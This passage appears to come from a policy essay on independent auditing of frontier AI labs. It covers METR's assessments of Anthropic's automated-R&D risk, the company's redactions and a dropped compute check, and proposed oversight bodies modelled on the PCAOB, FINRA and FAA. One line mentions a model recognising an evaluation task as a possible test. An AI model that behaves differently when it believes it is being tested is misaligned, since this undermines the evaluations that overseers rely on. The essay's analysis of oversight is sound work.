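The public wording was literally accurate if the figure was 1.97, but readers would have concluded that Anthropic was clearly below two, when the private evidence was much less certain. An outsider with only the public report could not have discovered this, which is the best argument for giving auditors access. The understatement concerned the pace of research, not the overall danger. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold.

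The review came out 113 days after the date it assessed, slightly longer than the usual gap between major model releases. By then, a warning about the July models was of limited use to anyone deciding how to treat the models that followed.

Anthropic also had the right to redact private information. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material. It listed the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks.

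Anthropic had a serious reason for the redactions, since a detailed account of how to speed up AI research could increase the danger METR was investigating. McCandlish admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Brinsa argues that METR controlled its conclusions but not the evidence, which was under Anthropic's control.

Financial auditors also withhold their evidence, giving investors a short opinion but not the working papers. But investors know what standard the auditor applied and can sometimes sue the firm, and the PCAOB can read the working papers. METR had to ask readers to trust its judgement without any of those safeguards. Secrecy would be easier to accept if a public inspector could see the unredacted version, even if nobody else could.

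Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion. A financial auditor whose client blocks necessary work can't issue a clean opinion and may have to give none. METR could only tell readers what had happened. It also noted that its willingness to criticise redactions might affect its future access to companies, a pressure that would remain even if evaluators were unpaid.

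The trial was fairly cheap. It took two and a half people eleven weeks, or about 1,100 hours, whereas one company's auditor spent 8,000 hours testing its financial controls in 2024, according to the audit committee member who spoke to GAO. A full safety audit would cover much more than one question, but a company with Anthropic's revenue could easily afford it. A shortage of people who can do the work is more likely to hold audits back. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that by October, Anthropic had given six METR employees desks, equipment and access to internal tools. METR had already run a pilot assessment with four developers in the spring, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and it can't put six people in every company.

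### Who would inspect the auditors

Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. The government would approve the nonprofit's standards, and the nonprofit could withdraw an audit firm's accreditation. For the worked claim, its inspectors could read METR's private notes, check whether the tests were independent of each other, and ask why the auditor had accepted a result when the model had identified the task as a possible test.

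Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has suggested a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). American brokerage firms fund FINRA, which writes rules for them, inspects them and can fine or expel them, while the SEC supervises it. Such a body could hire specialists at industry salaries and change its rules faster than Congress can. FINRA oversees roughly 3,000 firms, so it can punish almost any of them without risking much of its funding. But a body for frontier AI might depend on about a dozen companies, and would find it much harder to punish one that paid a tenth of its budget.

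Dario Amodei prefers testing like that of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must certify an aircraft design before airlines can fly it. The legislation he outlined in November 2026 would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside developers, and let the government block risky training. This would give the checker an authority that METR lacks, but the checker would still need good information. When the FAA certified the 737 MAX, Boeing hadn't properly explained MCAS to it.

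Existing rules are looser than any of these plans. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe their use of outside assessors, but it doesn't require an independent audit. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own practices while enabling public bodies to check their claims. It concludes that California still needs to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem and ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, so weaknesses in California's could spread.

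The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to assign responsibility for assessing how well they manage systemic risks, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. Gomez and colleagues point out that the company can choose who does the assessment, so an internal team could do it. The board would learn more, and a later oversight suit might reveal what it learned, but the code doesn't give the public an auditor's opinion. Anthropic has also signed what it calls the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

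None of these arrangements would make an officer personally answerable for a safety certificate, as Section 906 does for accounts. A law that did so would have to set the penalty carefully. Officers would certify only trivial claims if they could be punished for any that turned out to be wrong, but they might avoid checking whether claims were true if they could be punished only for those they knew to be false. A safety law could require officers to certify the reporting process as well as the claims, as Sarbanes-Oxley does, and treat a weakness the company disclosed promptly much more leniently than one it hid.

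Severe penalties for auditors are hard to use when few firms can do the work. After Arthur Andersen collapsed, the largest American companies had only four big accounting firms to choose from, which has given regulators reason to avoid putting another out of business. If only two or three organisations could audit a frontier model, withdrawing accreditation from one might leave several developers without an auditor. Fines and public inspection reports would be easier to use, at least until there were more auditors.
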